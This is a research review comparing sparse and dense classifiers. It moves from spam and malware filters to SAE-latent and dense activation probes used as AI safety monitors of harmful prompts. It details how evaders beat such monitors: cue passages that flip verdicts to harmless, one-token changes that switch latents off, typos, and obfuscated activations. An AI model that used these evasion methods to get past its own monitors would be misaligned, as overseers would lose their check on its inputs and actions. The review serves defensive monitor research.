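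Both filters lost performance most gradually when trained with a penalty on the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equality. The dual-norm result predicts this for an evader with an ℓ1 budget. There is much less evidence on the opposite case, in which the evader makes small changes to many features. It comes from a single handwritten 9, altered until the classifiers mistook it for an 8. The standard and elastic-net classifiers better resisted faint changes across the whole image, while the classifiers with the largest-weight and octagonal penalties better resisted large changes to a few pixels. Because the elastic net can set many weights to zero, this example is at least consistent with the theory that sparsity need not make a classifier easier to evade under an ℓ2 budget.

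Demontis and colleagues tuned each classifier to maximise a score that rewarded accuracy, even weights and zero weights. An operator who tuned a standard SVM for accuracy alone might get less even weights than theirs, and a filter that is easier to evade.

### A dial between sparsity and security

Sparse weights take less space to store and are easier to read, so Demontis and colleagues wanted a penalty between the two extremes. They call their mixed penalty, (1 − ρ)·Σ|wᵢ| + ρ·max|wᵢ|, octagonal because its contour lines are octagons when there are two weights.

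Suppose the largest weight is 0.5 and training could raise the weight of another word from zero to 0.3. The largest weight stays the same, so the penalty rises by 0.3 × (1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 the increase is 0.03, and even a weakly informative word may reduce the training errors enough to outweigh it. With ρ = 0.1 the increase is 0.27, and most such words keep a weight of zero. Raising ρ therefore gives more words a non-zero weight and lowers the largest weight. In the spam and PDF tests, the octagonal classifier was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights than the most secure classifier.

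On the PDF files, the octagonal classifier was also harder to evade than the standard SVM, although its weights were less even. Evenness ignores the signs of the weights, which matter here because the evader could only add keywords. A filter with one weight of 1 and ninety-nine of −0.01 has an evenness of only 0.02, but the evader needs fifty additions to remove a margin of 0.5. A filter with fifty weights of 0.1 and fifty of −0.1 has an evenness of 1, but five additions are enough. Demontis and colleagues consider the mismatch negligible because evenness still helped them tune the trade-off. That may be true for tuning, but anyone using evenness to choose between the two finished classifiers would have picked the one that was easier to evade.

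### A larger test on Android apps

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) applied even weights to Drebin, a linear detector of malicious Android apps. They capped the size of each weight instead of adding a penalty. Drebin's features record such things as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The researchers used data from 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps and kept 10,000 of more than a million features.

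At a 1% false-positive rate, the standard detector caught only 60% of malware after the evader had changed two features. The capped detector fell to that rate only after fifteen changes. Demontis and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between security and sparsity, because a secure model must use many features, some of them redundant. Both detectors had the same 10,000 features, so the test compared uneven weights with even ones rather than a short list of features with a long one. But they also note that Drebin normally gives weight to only a small fraction of its features, so the standard detector was fairly sparse in practice.

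The cap slightly reduced detection of unaltered malware. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) reimplemented the capped detector and also found it less accurate than the standard one. The paper attributes part of the drop in accuracy to the defence itself and part to training that converged less well.

### Averaging, and what the evader knows

Making weights more even was an older idea in spam filtering. Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, observed that training gives the largest weights to the words that best separate the training emails, and that spammers can often guess those words. One of their remedies trains several linear classifiers on the same emails, leaving out a different random set of words for each, and averages the weights. If "lottery" is the best clue, a classifier trained without it has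 to rely more on weaker clues such as "claim", so the average depends less on "lottery". The average is one linear classifier, so it takes no more computation to run than a classifier trained the usual way. Kolcz and Teo found that this method made the weights more even.

Later tests on 40,000 emails, with a filter that read 20,000 words, compared hiding words with bagging, in which each classifier trains on a random resample of the emails. These tests measured evenness on a slightly different scale from 0 to 1, based on how much of the total weight the largest weights hold. Bagging twenty SVMs raised evenness from 0.233 to as much as 0.274 with no loss of accuracy, and made the filter harder to evade in every configuration. Hiding words never made the SVM harder to evade, including in cases where it made the weights slightly more even.

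The ranking reversed for SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that adds up the weighted results of several hundred yes-or-no tests. Hiding tests raised the SVM's evenness from 0.147 to as much as 0.434 and nearly always made it harder to evade, while bagging changed little. A plausible reason is that only nine of SpamAssassin's tests were highly informative. Hiding tests forces some classifiers to do without them, but bagging doesn't, because it only resamples the emails. SpamAssassin's developers had adjusted its default weights by hand to make the filter more robust. Those weights were more even still, at 0.601, but slightly less accurate than the learned weights on unaltered mail.

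These figures are for an evader who knows the exact weights. Against one of the word-based filters, such an evader needed to change fewer than 20 words to cut performance from 0.099 to 0.08, out of a maximum of 0.1. An evader with a partly scrambled ranking of the words needed to change more than 60, and one who picked words at random needed more than 400. SpamAssassin's default weights, which are more evenly spread than those of a single trained classifier, did worse against random changes. An evader who changes features blindly will usually miss the few that matter, so concentrated weights can be an advantage as long as the evader doesn't know which features those are.

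### Choosing features that are hard to change

A filter with room for only a hundred features doesn't have to use the hundred most accurate ones. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, start from earlier evidence that a smaller feature set can leave accuracy intact and still make a filter easier to evade. Their method looks for the feature set θ that maximises

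G(θ) + λ·S(θ)

where G is the accuracy on unaltered data and S is the hardness of evasion, meaning the average smallest change that gets a malicious example past the filter. For yes-or-no features, this is the number of features the evader must change. A larger λ gives more importance to security. The method adds or removes one feature at a time, and at every step it trains a classifier for each candidate set and simulates evasion against it. This is slow, but an operator has to do it only once.

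For spam, Zhang and colleagues began with 500 words and used a linear SVM. They compared filters that read 100, 200, 300 or 400 words chosen by their method with filters that read the same number of words chosen for accuracy alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, their filters caught significantly more of the altered spam at every size and did not differ significantly on unaltered spam. But an evader who knew which words the filter read, and had only a substitute filter trained on 500 emails, could still get almost any message through by changing up to 20 words.

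For PDF files they used a non-linear SVM and kept between 23 and 91 of the 114 keywords. Their filters did better in most cases, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the evader knew the filter exactly. The method mainly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files. An evader who can only add keywords can't reduce those counts, so the gain came from choosing features that are hard for the evader to change in the direction that helps evasion. Two filters with the same number of features can therefore differ in how easy they are to evade, and the designer of a sparse filter can partly control this.

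Zhang and colleagues also checked whether measuring evenness could replace the slow simulations. They trained 200 linear spam classifiers on 200 emails each and found almost no correlation between how even a classifier's weights were and how hard it was to evade. This contradicts the simple claim that more even weights make a classifier harder to evade, but not necessarily the experiments above. Demontis and colleagues compared classifiers built to have very different weights, whereas these 200 came from the same training procedure and may have differed too little in evenness to reveal a relationship. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that evenness is calculated from the weights without considering the data.

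### Even weights and uneven contributions

The data matter even when all the weights are equal, because a feature that is absent from an example adds nothing to its score. Suppose a filter gives a hundred words a weight of 0.1 each and flags any email that scores above 0.25. A spam message with fifty of the words scores 5, and the sender would have to remove forty-eight of them to get past the filter. A message with three of the words scores 0.3, and removing one is enough.

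Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, measured evenness on individual examples. They trained five kinds of classifier, linear and non-linear, on two large collections of Android apps. For each of 1,000 malicious apps per collection, they multiplied every feature's value by the slope of the score with respect to that feature. In a linear classifier the slope is the feature's weight, so the product is the feature's contribution to the score. The evenness of these contributions correlated strongly with robustness, but the evenness of the slopes alone did not reliably predict it. A linear classifier has the same slopes for every app, so they can't be used to identify which apps are easy to disguise.

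In an example with one malicious app, the most influential feature accounted for 1.89% of the total contributions in a non-linear SVM and 0.93% in a linear SVM with capped weights. Evading the non-linear SVM required adding 31 features, and evading the capped one required adding 39.

### From words to latents

The point about contributions applies directly to probes on SAE latents, because very few latents are active at once. Even if a probe has equal weights on 1,000 latents, its score on a particular text may come from only two or three of them. On that text, it would then be about as easy to evade as a probe that reads only those two or three. An operator can check for this by multiplying each latent's value by its weight on the texts the monitor flags, but not by counting the probe's non-zero weights.

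The counts of changed features don't carry over to activation monitors in the same way, because nobody edits a latent directly. Zhang and colleagues describe a general version of this difficulty, the inverse feature-mapping problem, in which an evader may know which feature values would get past the filter but have no obvious way to produce a real example that has them. They therefore list the changes that people can make to real examples and search only among those. The search may miss the easiest evasion, but it finds only examples that can actually be made. For an activation monitor, the list would contain changes to the text, each of which can move many latents together. If one rewording lowers fifteen latents, a gap like the one in the Android test, between two changes and fifteen, could disappear.

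One of the older experiments roughly parallels such broad changes. Demontis and colleagues ran malicious apps through a commercial tool that disguises program code without targeting any particular detector. The tool altered many features at once but left the permissions and other declared properties mostly intact. Every detector still caught at least 90% of the malware at a 1% false-positive rate, and the detectors with more even weights generally did somewhat better than the standard one. SpamAssassin's results under random changes suggest the opposite, so it remains unclear from these experiments whether even weights help against changes that aren't aimed at the filter.

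## Comparisons of sparse and dense probes on unfamiliar data

A probe can fail without anyone trying to evade it if it relies on a pattern that held in its training texts but doesn't hold in the texts it is used on. In most direct comparisons, dense probes have held up better than sparse ones on unfamiliar data. The main exceptions are "SAE probes" that read a thousand latents or more, and their results are little evidence about probes that read ten. Many researchers had expected sparse probes to do better. If a probe reads only a few latents, and each one stands for a meaningful concept such as violence, it has little capacity to fit accidental patterns in the training data, while a dense probe has thousands of free weights and can fit almost any pattern.

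### The case for a few latents

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that published mostly negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in March 2025, distinguish three things a probe can learn. The true signal holds on all data. Noise is a pattern found only in the training examples, and it matters less as the training set grows. An accidental correlation holds throughout the source of the training data, so a probe that relies on it can do well on fresh examples from that source but fail on data from elsewhere.

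Their own data contained an accidental correlation. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and some of them were questions. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and all of them were commands. One of the latents that best separated the two groups activated on question marks. A probe relying on it would have done well on any new sample from the same two collections, but badly on harmful questions.

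Tests on unfamiliar data can reveal that a probe relies on a superficial cue, such as a question mark. An evader could exploit that cue, since adding a question mark doesn't make a request less harmful. But researchers choose test data without reference to the probe, so these tests measure how often it fails when no one is searching for its weak points. Suppose a sparse probe misses 2% of harmful texts from a new source and a dense probe misses 5%. The sparse probe is still easier to evade if people can reword almost any text to resemble the ones it misses, but can reword only a few to resemble the ones the dense probe misses.

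### From one latent to fifty

The DeepMind team trained probes to detect harmful intent from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. They also wrapped some harmful texts in innocent tasks, such as counting the words. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that had not appeared in training.

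The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap with the dense probe, and those with about twenty classified familiar prompts almost perfectly. They still did worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, though the team had predicted they would do better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap between the sparse and dense probes.

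Some of the loss came from the SAE rather than the number of weights. Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on ĥ, the SAE's approximation of the activation vector h. Compared with dense probes on h itself, their AUROC was only 0.002 lower on fresh prompts from familiar sources but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 lower after the additional chat training. The SAE had discarded information that the probes needed mainly on unfamiliar data. Comparing a sparse probe on latents with a dense probe on h therefore mixes the effect of having few weights with the effect of losing information in the SAE.

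The study covers one concept, and the dense probe scored so close to the maximum that a sparse probe could not have clearly beaten it. The team had also used the latents to find and remove accidental cues before training. They acknowledge that this probably helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same cues.

They suggest several reasons for the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may represent those concepts badly or lack some of them. The SAE may also represent accidental cues as cleanly as the true signal. Sparsity would then limit how many cues a probe uses without improving their quality, and a sparse probe would have selected the question-mark latent among its first.

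Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the results, argued that even a perfect SAE might not have changed the outcome. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thinks a fairer test of interpretability would let a person use the latents' labels to choose which ones a probe may read.

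### Sixteen latents and 128

Kantamneni and colleagues examined a much wider range of tasks. With many SAEs and probe sizes to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the baseline on almost any test set by luck. To avoid this problem, they simulated a practitioner who has several probing methods and picks the one that does best on validation data. They then added SAE probes with 16 and 128 latents to the available methods and checked whether the practitioner's choice did better on the test data.

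With plentiful, balanced data, adding SAE probes to the candidate methods slightly lowered average test performance. An SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes also didn't help on average when positive examples made up as little as 5% or as much as 95% of the data. For wrong labels, the researchers compared a 128-latent SAE probe directly with dense logistic regression, because the validation labels were corrupted too. The SAE probe had no advantage, even with up to half the training labels flipped at random.

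The comparison on unfamiliar data used eight tasks with altered test texts. Some texts were translated, some had names changed or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters, and others were harder versions of grammar and logic tests. Dense logistic regression generally did better than the sparse probes. In the "living room" task, the most relevant latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the original English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. It was not active on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for English but did not indicate this limitation.

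Removing latents with irrelevant labels helped slightly in this task and raised AUROC by 0.052 in another, but these gains were much smaller than the performance lost when the data changed. A third task needed all eight of its latents. The relevant latents were too narrow, and this was therefore probably a bigger problem than accidental cues. A person reading the labels would have had no reason to reject these latents.

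One result did favour fewer latents. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single latent matched the vote more often than a 128-latent probe, which did considerably better than the dense probe. This is plausibly because a probe with fewer free weights is less able to learn the annotators' mistakes. All three were about equally accurate on the full test set.

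### A thousand latents, pooled over the text

The OpenAI study by Tillman and Mossing appears to contradict other comparisons. Their SAE probe, which reads the maximum value that each of about 1,000 latents reaches over the text, generally outperformed a dense probe that reads the last token's activation vector. The tasks included detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions.

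The advantage did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and also trained them on one conversation format and tested them on another. They compared how the probes did on the new data when performance on the familiar data was equal, which few other studies do. By this measure, the SAE probe did worse than the dense one in two of four comparisons. The weakness appeared mainly when the language changed, as with the "living room" latent. The test set had only 522 passages before they split it by language or format, so small differences may be due to chance.

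Pooling explains part of the SAE probe's success on familiar data. Suppose the activation vector has two coordinates, and the first minus the second indicates harmful content. A text has two tokens, one harmless with values (3, 3) and one harmful with values (2, 0). Taking the maximum of each coordinate across the tokens gives (3, 3), whose difference is zero, so the probe can't detect the harmful token. A latent that computes the difference for each token gives 0 and 2, and the maximum is 2. Consistent with this, Tillman and Mossing found that pooling greatly improved probes on latents but worsened probes on raw activations.

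A dense probe can also read the whole text if it combines the coordinates before pooling. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with an attention probe, which uses one learned set of weights to score each token and another to decide how much each token counts. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes that read only the last token beat a last-token baseline 2.2% of the time. Pooling the latents across tokens, as Anthropic had done in its earlier feature classifiers, raised the win rate to 19.6%. When the baselines included attention probes, which also read the whole text, the win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent advantage of pooled latents disappeared.

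Tillman and Mossing tried adding a question to the prompt, such as whether the passage contains violence, then reading the last token's raw activations with a dense probe. This probe matched the pooled latents when training data were plentiful, did better when data were scarce, and never transferred worse than the ordinary dense probe. It needs more computation because the model has to process the question. Tillman and Mossing didn't test an attention probe.

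How much pooling helps depends on which tokens carry the information. Smith and colleagues gained little from it, probably because Gemma aggregates evidence of harmful intent at the token that ends the user's turn. In the OpenAI study, pooling made SAE probes worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and reading latents only at the last token restored much of the performance.

### Classifiers on the whole dictionary

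The clearest positive result comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes its system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones. On the real messages, probes on SAE latents lost much less recall (the share of personal details found) than probes on raw activations. Attention probes lost less than ordinary dense probes but still did worse than the SAE probes. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

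These probes were not sparse, because Goodfire gave a random forest (a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees) access to a dictionary of 32,768 latents. The result supports using SAE latents as inputs, but it isn't evidence for reading only a few of them. Pooling can't explain the result, because the SAE probe classified each token separately.

Goodfire offers several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The move from synthetic to real messages may have been a larger change than those in earlier studies, and labelling individual tokens is a different task from judging whole prompts. Its dictionary also had eight latents per coordinate of the activation vector, while earlier studies mostly used 32, and a larger dictionary may split concepts into narrower latents that generalise poorly.

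Language may also have affected the results. Goodfire trained its SAE on English and Japanese text. On familiar data, the SAE probes beat the activation probes in Japanese and mixed-language tests but not in English alone. The Japanese test used a somewhat different model and SAE, so the results are not strictly comparable across languages. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal details and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and nobody else can repeat the test on Rakuten's private messages.

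*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a public test with 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, then ran 17 rounds, each time leaving one dataset out of training and testing on it. For dense probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in an ordinary test to 0.912 on the omitted datasets. Logistic regression on 131,072 SAE latents reached only 0.838 on the omitted datasets. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe did better than the dense one, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3%.

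Even the Llama result is mixed. Average accuracy was 81.8% for the dense probe and 74.5% for the SAE probe, but the SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 omitted datasets. About five points of the seven-point gap came from one large dataset of instructions planted in outside content, on which the dense probe scored 63.1% and the SAE probe 26.1%. The averages are therefore a weak basis for ranking the two kinds of probe.

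Fomin also looked for latents whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. If latent j has weight w_j after training on everything and w_j^(−i) after training without dataset i, its retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A latent whose weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.125. Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the fifty most heavily weighted latents were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure rises from 14% to 56% as the cut-off rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

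Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy from the latents and 86% to 89% from raw activations. So converting activations into latents did not hide the accidental cues, and may have made them easier to use. But zeroing the fourteen shortcut latents on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because the remaining latents compensated. A probe with ten latents would have fewer left to compensate. Fomin warns that a small loss on held-out datasets would not show that a probe can withstand prompts designed to evade it.

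### Testing the dictionary itself

The hypothesis in favour of sparse probes depends on latents corresponding to meaningful concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good probe results are evidence of this. They trained SAEs with the encoder or decoder directions fixed at random values, or with the decoder directions kept close to a random starting point. They then built probes from the single best latent for tasks such as identifying a profession, a language or a news topic. The partly random SAEs reached an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72 for normally trained SAEs and 0.50 for guessing.

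Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. A sparse probe can therefore be accurate even if its latents don't correspond to anything the model uses. The latents' labels are only limited evidence that they do, because the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated test of interpretability, close to the normal ones' 0.90. However, Korznikov and colleagues tested only familiar data, and latents that match a concept by chance may do worse when the data change.

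They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, although they reproduced 71% of the variance in the activations. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. If real activations are similar, an SAE may lack latents for the rare and dangerous topics that are most important for a monitor to detect.

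*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied one kind of unfamiliar data, new combinations of known concepts. If threats always appear with profanity in the training texts, a probe can detect threats by responding to profanity, and it will then miss a polite threat. Superposition makes the problem worse for linear probes, because the activations may contain a concept that no single weighted sum can pick out reliably. In one of the paper's calculations, a model has a million possible concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. Recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable non-linear method but about 20,000 with a linear one.

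On artificial data with known concepts, a method that was given the true dictionary and solved for the active concepts separately for each example was about 97% accurate on new combinations. With a dictionary learned by an older technique, the same method reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe on raw activations, but it fell behind as the number of concepts grew. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the better method did not help, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the SAE's dictionary. Their classifiers could use every latent, so the experiment shows that better features might transfer well, but not that a probe should read only a few.

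Better SAE training has narrowed the gap somewhat. One known defect of SAEs is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may respond only to short ones. A sparse probe that relies on the general latent then misses some cases that the latent's label seems to cover. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens with "..." while training the SAE, to break up words that usually occur together.

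On the eight altered tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, this raised the average AUROC by 1.48 percentage points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 for Gemma-2-2B, but dense probes on raw activations were still better. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used a dictionary of only 4,096 latents, much smaller than those in most of the other comparisons, and it is unclear whether a bigger one would produce as large a gain.

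### Ordinary typing errors

Dense probes perform well but aren't robust to every harmless change. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added ordinary typing errors to prompts, such as slips to a neighbouring key, stray capitals and wrong punctuation. With about three character changes per message, a dense linear probe on the last token of the user's message detected 85.4% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 97.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

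A typing error rotated the activation vector at its position by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. Errors near the end of a message therefore do the most harm to a probe that reads only the last token. A non-linear probe on the last token lost as much performance as the linear one, while probes that read more of the message lost far less.

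| Dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B | Loss with a few errors, mostly near the end | Loss with an error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token of the message | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |
| Non-linear, average over all tokens | 0.3 points | 16.8 points |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

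The losses are drops in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Averaging over the whole message dilutes a few errors, but not errors that occur throughout. Attention and maximum pooling can give more weight to the tokens that still carry a clear signal. The pooling rule also matters when conversations are much longer than the training texts, as with the probes built for Gemini.

David and colleagues also reduced the last-token probe's loss without changing its design. Training it on prompts with typing errors cut the loss to 3.7 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and retraining the probe to read at the end of that text cut the loss to 0.6 points, because the effect of the errors had faded by that point.

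They tested no sparse probes. A sparse probe that read latents at the last token would start from the same displaced activation vector, so it would probably perform worse too. Latents close to their cut-offs could also drop to zero. Most comparisons of sparse and dense probes read a single token or pool activations differently for the two kinds, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sparsity from that of where the probe reads.

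## Tests with inputs altered on purpose

Unfamiliar datasets and typing errors lower a probe's score by accident, but an evader looks for the changes that lower it most. Researchers have misled both sparse and dense monitors by altering inputs on purpose. The tests do not show which kind fails first, because in most of them the researchers either aimed the alterations at only one kind of monitor or did not aim them at a monitor at all.

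An adaptive test alters inputs to evade the specific monitor being tested. A transferred test reuses alterations made against a different target, such as another monitor or a model with no monitor. A monitor usually looks stronger in a transferred test because the alterations weren't designed to evade it.

### An accidental cue for "harmless"

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early test of this kind in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on synthetic data to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. One classifier used SAE latents, and another used raw activations from the same middle layer of the model. The team described the results as preliminary.

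To see what the latent-based classifier had learned, the researchers looked at the texts on which its most important latents were active. One latent, whose large negative weight pushed the verdict towards "harmless", responded to a stylistic cue unrelated to danger. The classifier had learned an accidental correlation from three of the synthetic datasets, where this latent was active on 10% to 15% of the texts and most of those texts were harmless.

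Bricken and colleagues then wrote three short passages containing the cue and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers had rated the original prompts as very likely harmful, but they rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless. For comparison, the researchers looked for cues in the raw-activation classifier, starting from the coordinates with the largest weights. When they added those cues, both classifiers still flagged the great majority of the prompts.

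Readable latents therefore made the weakness easier to find, but the dense classifier had it too, because it had learned the same correlation from the same data. The cue was just harder to see in its unlabelled weights. Switching from latents to raw activations would not have fixed the problem, and anyone able to inspect latents of the same model could still find the cue there and use it against the dense classifier.

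The weak results from the raw-activation search don't show that dense classifiers have fewer such cues. The search examined coordinates one at a time, and a cue can be spread across many coordinates without standing out in any of them. Suppose a cue shifts each of 4,000 coordinates by 0.01, and each coordinate has a weight of 0.05 with the same sign as the shift. Each coordinate changes the score by 0.0005, but together they change it by 2.

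The test also doesn't show which of the two classifiers is easier to evade, because both failed on nearly every altered prompt. The latent-based classifier may not have been sparse, because the penalty on the absolute values of its weights didn't fix how many stayed non-zero. Bricken and colleagues did train shallow decision trees that read only a few latents, but the altered-prompt results don't include these trees, which were less accurate than logistic regression.

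### What the defender gains

Before deployment, defenders can read the same labels that evaders can. Bricken and colleagues set the suspicious latent to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but didn't change on the one they call "human", as one would expect from an accidental correlation. A developer who judged the change only by the synthetic tests might well have put the latent back.

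They don't report whether the retrained classifier recognised the 900 altered prompts. It may not have, because other latents can respond to parts of the same cue. When Fomin zeroed fourteen shortcut latents, the remaining ones compensated almost completely. Expanding the training data with harmful examples that contain the cue is probably a more dependable remedy. This would also help a dense classifier, once someone had found the cue.

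Fomin offers a way to narrow the search. Fomin multiplies each latent's contribution to a verdict by its retention, the stability of its weight across datasets. If one latent contributes 2.0 with a retention of 0.1 and another contributes 0.5 with a retention of 0.9, their adjusted contributions are 0.2 and 0.45, so the second moves ahead of the first. This adjustment changed the order of the top twenty latents for about 98% of prompts. Fomin intended it to make explanations more reliable, and it does not change the verdicts. Someone looking for weaknesses should instead examine the latents that it moves down the list, because those have a large influence that depends on particular datasets.

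The latent-based classifier also had an advantage on some altered text. Bricken and colleagues translated one synthetic dataset into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some of it in base64, which represents data as letters and digits. On this version, the latent-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, and the raw-activation classifier had 0.90. The gap was smaller on the original dataset. In another example, rewriting a harmless medical question in text-message spelling changed the label the raw-activation classifier gave it, but not the label from the latent-based one.

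This robustness is useful because people may translate or encode a request to get it past a monitor. But nobody chose the translations or codes that caused the most errors in either classifier. The advantage also depended on the set-up. The SAE had trained on extra biology text, and the classifier took each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. On the "human" dataset, reading only the last token worked better. Bricken and colleagues suggest that pooling may have let the classifier overfit the synthetic data, since pooling supplies about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues and Tillman and Mossing later found that latent-based probes did worse than dense ones when the language changed, so the result may not hold for other topics and dictionaries.

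### Changing a single token

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Li, Srinivas and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on latents. They changed or added one token in short texts, most of them 5 to 30 tokens long, and recorded the effect on the latents. The texts were harmful and harmless instructions, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art and science. The models were Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. The researchers followed each text with a short instruction to say what the text was about, and read the latents at the end of that instruction.

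The effect on whole sets of latents was measured by overlap, the share of the most active latents that two texts have in common. If 100 latents are active on the original text and 25 of them are still among the most active after the change, the overlap is 25%. Changing one token typically cut the overlap with the original text to between 20% and 30%. When the goal was to make the latents resemble those of an unrelated text, changing one token could nearly double the overlap with that text.

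To test single latents, the researchers chose ones that were active on one text and inactive on another, then tried to switch them on or off. They succeeded with over 60% of the latents overall and about 90% when switching one off. These rates average attempts at every position in the text, including unpromising ones, and the researchers expect more computing power to raise them. An evader who could pick the best position would also do better.

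Switching off a latent that signals harm can make a monitor miss a case, and switching one on can cause a false alarm. The figures for whole sets, though alarming, are weak evidence about a probe that reads ten particular latents, because those ten may remain in the set, or the ones that disappear may have contributed little to the score. The figure for single latents is more relevant, but being able to switch off 90% of latents one at a time doesn't mean that one token can switch off ten together. Each may need its own change if they respond to different things in the text, though one change may lower them all if they share a cause.

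Li and colleagues measured changes in latents but did not test whether the model would still carry out a harmful request after the change. Swapping one word in a ten-word request can remove part of its meaning. When the models summarised the altered texts, the inserted tokens rarely appeared in the summaries, so much of the meaning seems to have survived. These summaries are weaker evidence than the model's answers, which a full test of evasion would need to check.

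### Synonyms and the cut-off

Ordinary rewording also changes which latents are active. Li and colleagues used a language model to write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap with the original latents fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. However, no synonym switched any of the selected latents on or off in any of the five combinations they tested.

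That second result covers a narrow set of latents, because they tried to switch off only the most active ones, which lie furthest above the cut-off, and to switch on only the least active. Even deliberate changes could not activate the latter, probably because many of them never activate on any text. A weakly active latent can behave quite differently. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) gives examples from TopK SAEs in which a paraphrase pushes a latent out of the active set. In one, a latent ranked 128th on the original sentence and 205th on the paraphrase, a change that depended on a margin of only 0.035.

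A sparse probe may therefore be fairly stable under rewording if its score comes from strongly active latents, and much less stable if it comes from latents near their cut-offs. An operator can check which case applies by recording how far each of the probe's latents is above its cut-off on the texts the monitor flags.

### Why the dense probes kept working

Li and colleagues also checked whether their one-token changes had destroyed the information in the underlying activations. They trained dense linear probes to recognise a text's general topic, such as whether an instruction was harmful or a headline was about business. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 altered texts per probe, the share of missed cases rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. For harmful instructions, the increases on the three models were 2.3, 0.8 and 0 points.

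The activations evidently still contained the topic, so much of the instability came from the SAE rather than the language model. But the check does not compare sparse and dense probes fairly, because the researchers optimised the changes against the SAE alone and then reused them on the dense probes.

Suppose, for example, that the activation vector has two coordinates. A dense probe reads the first, and a latent reads the second and outputs zero when that coordinate is below 1.0. If a change to the text moves the vector from (3, 1.1) to (3, 0.9), the latent switches off but the dense probe's score stays the same. Someone trying to evade the dense probe would have tried to lower the first coordinate instead.

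The tests also measured different things, since the dense probes had to recognise one topic while the SAE was checked for whether the same latents stayed active. A sparse probe trained to recognise the same topic might have kept working even with three-quarters of the active latents replaced. The dense probes could also have lost much of their margin without missing many more texts, because a text counts as missed only if its score falls below the threshold.

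*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) and *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025) report that inputs optimised against dense monitors have also evaded them.

### Detecting altered images
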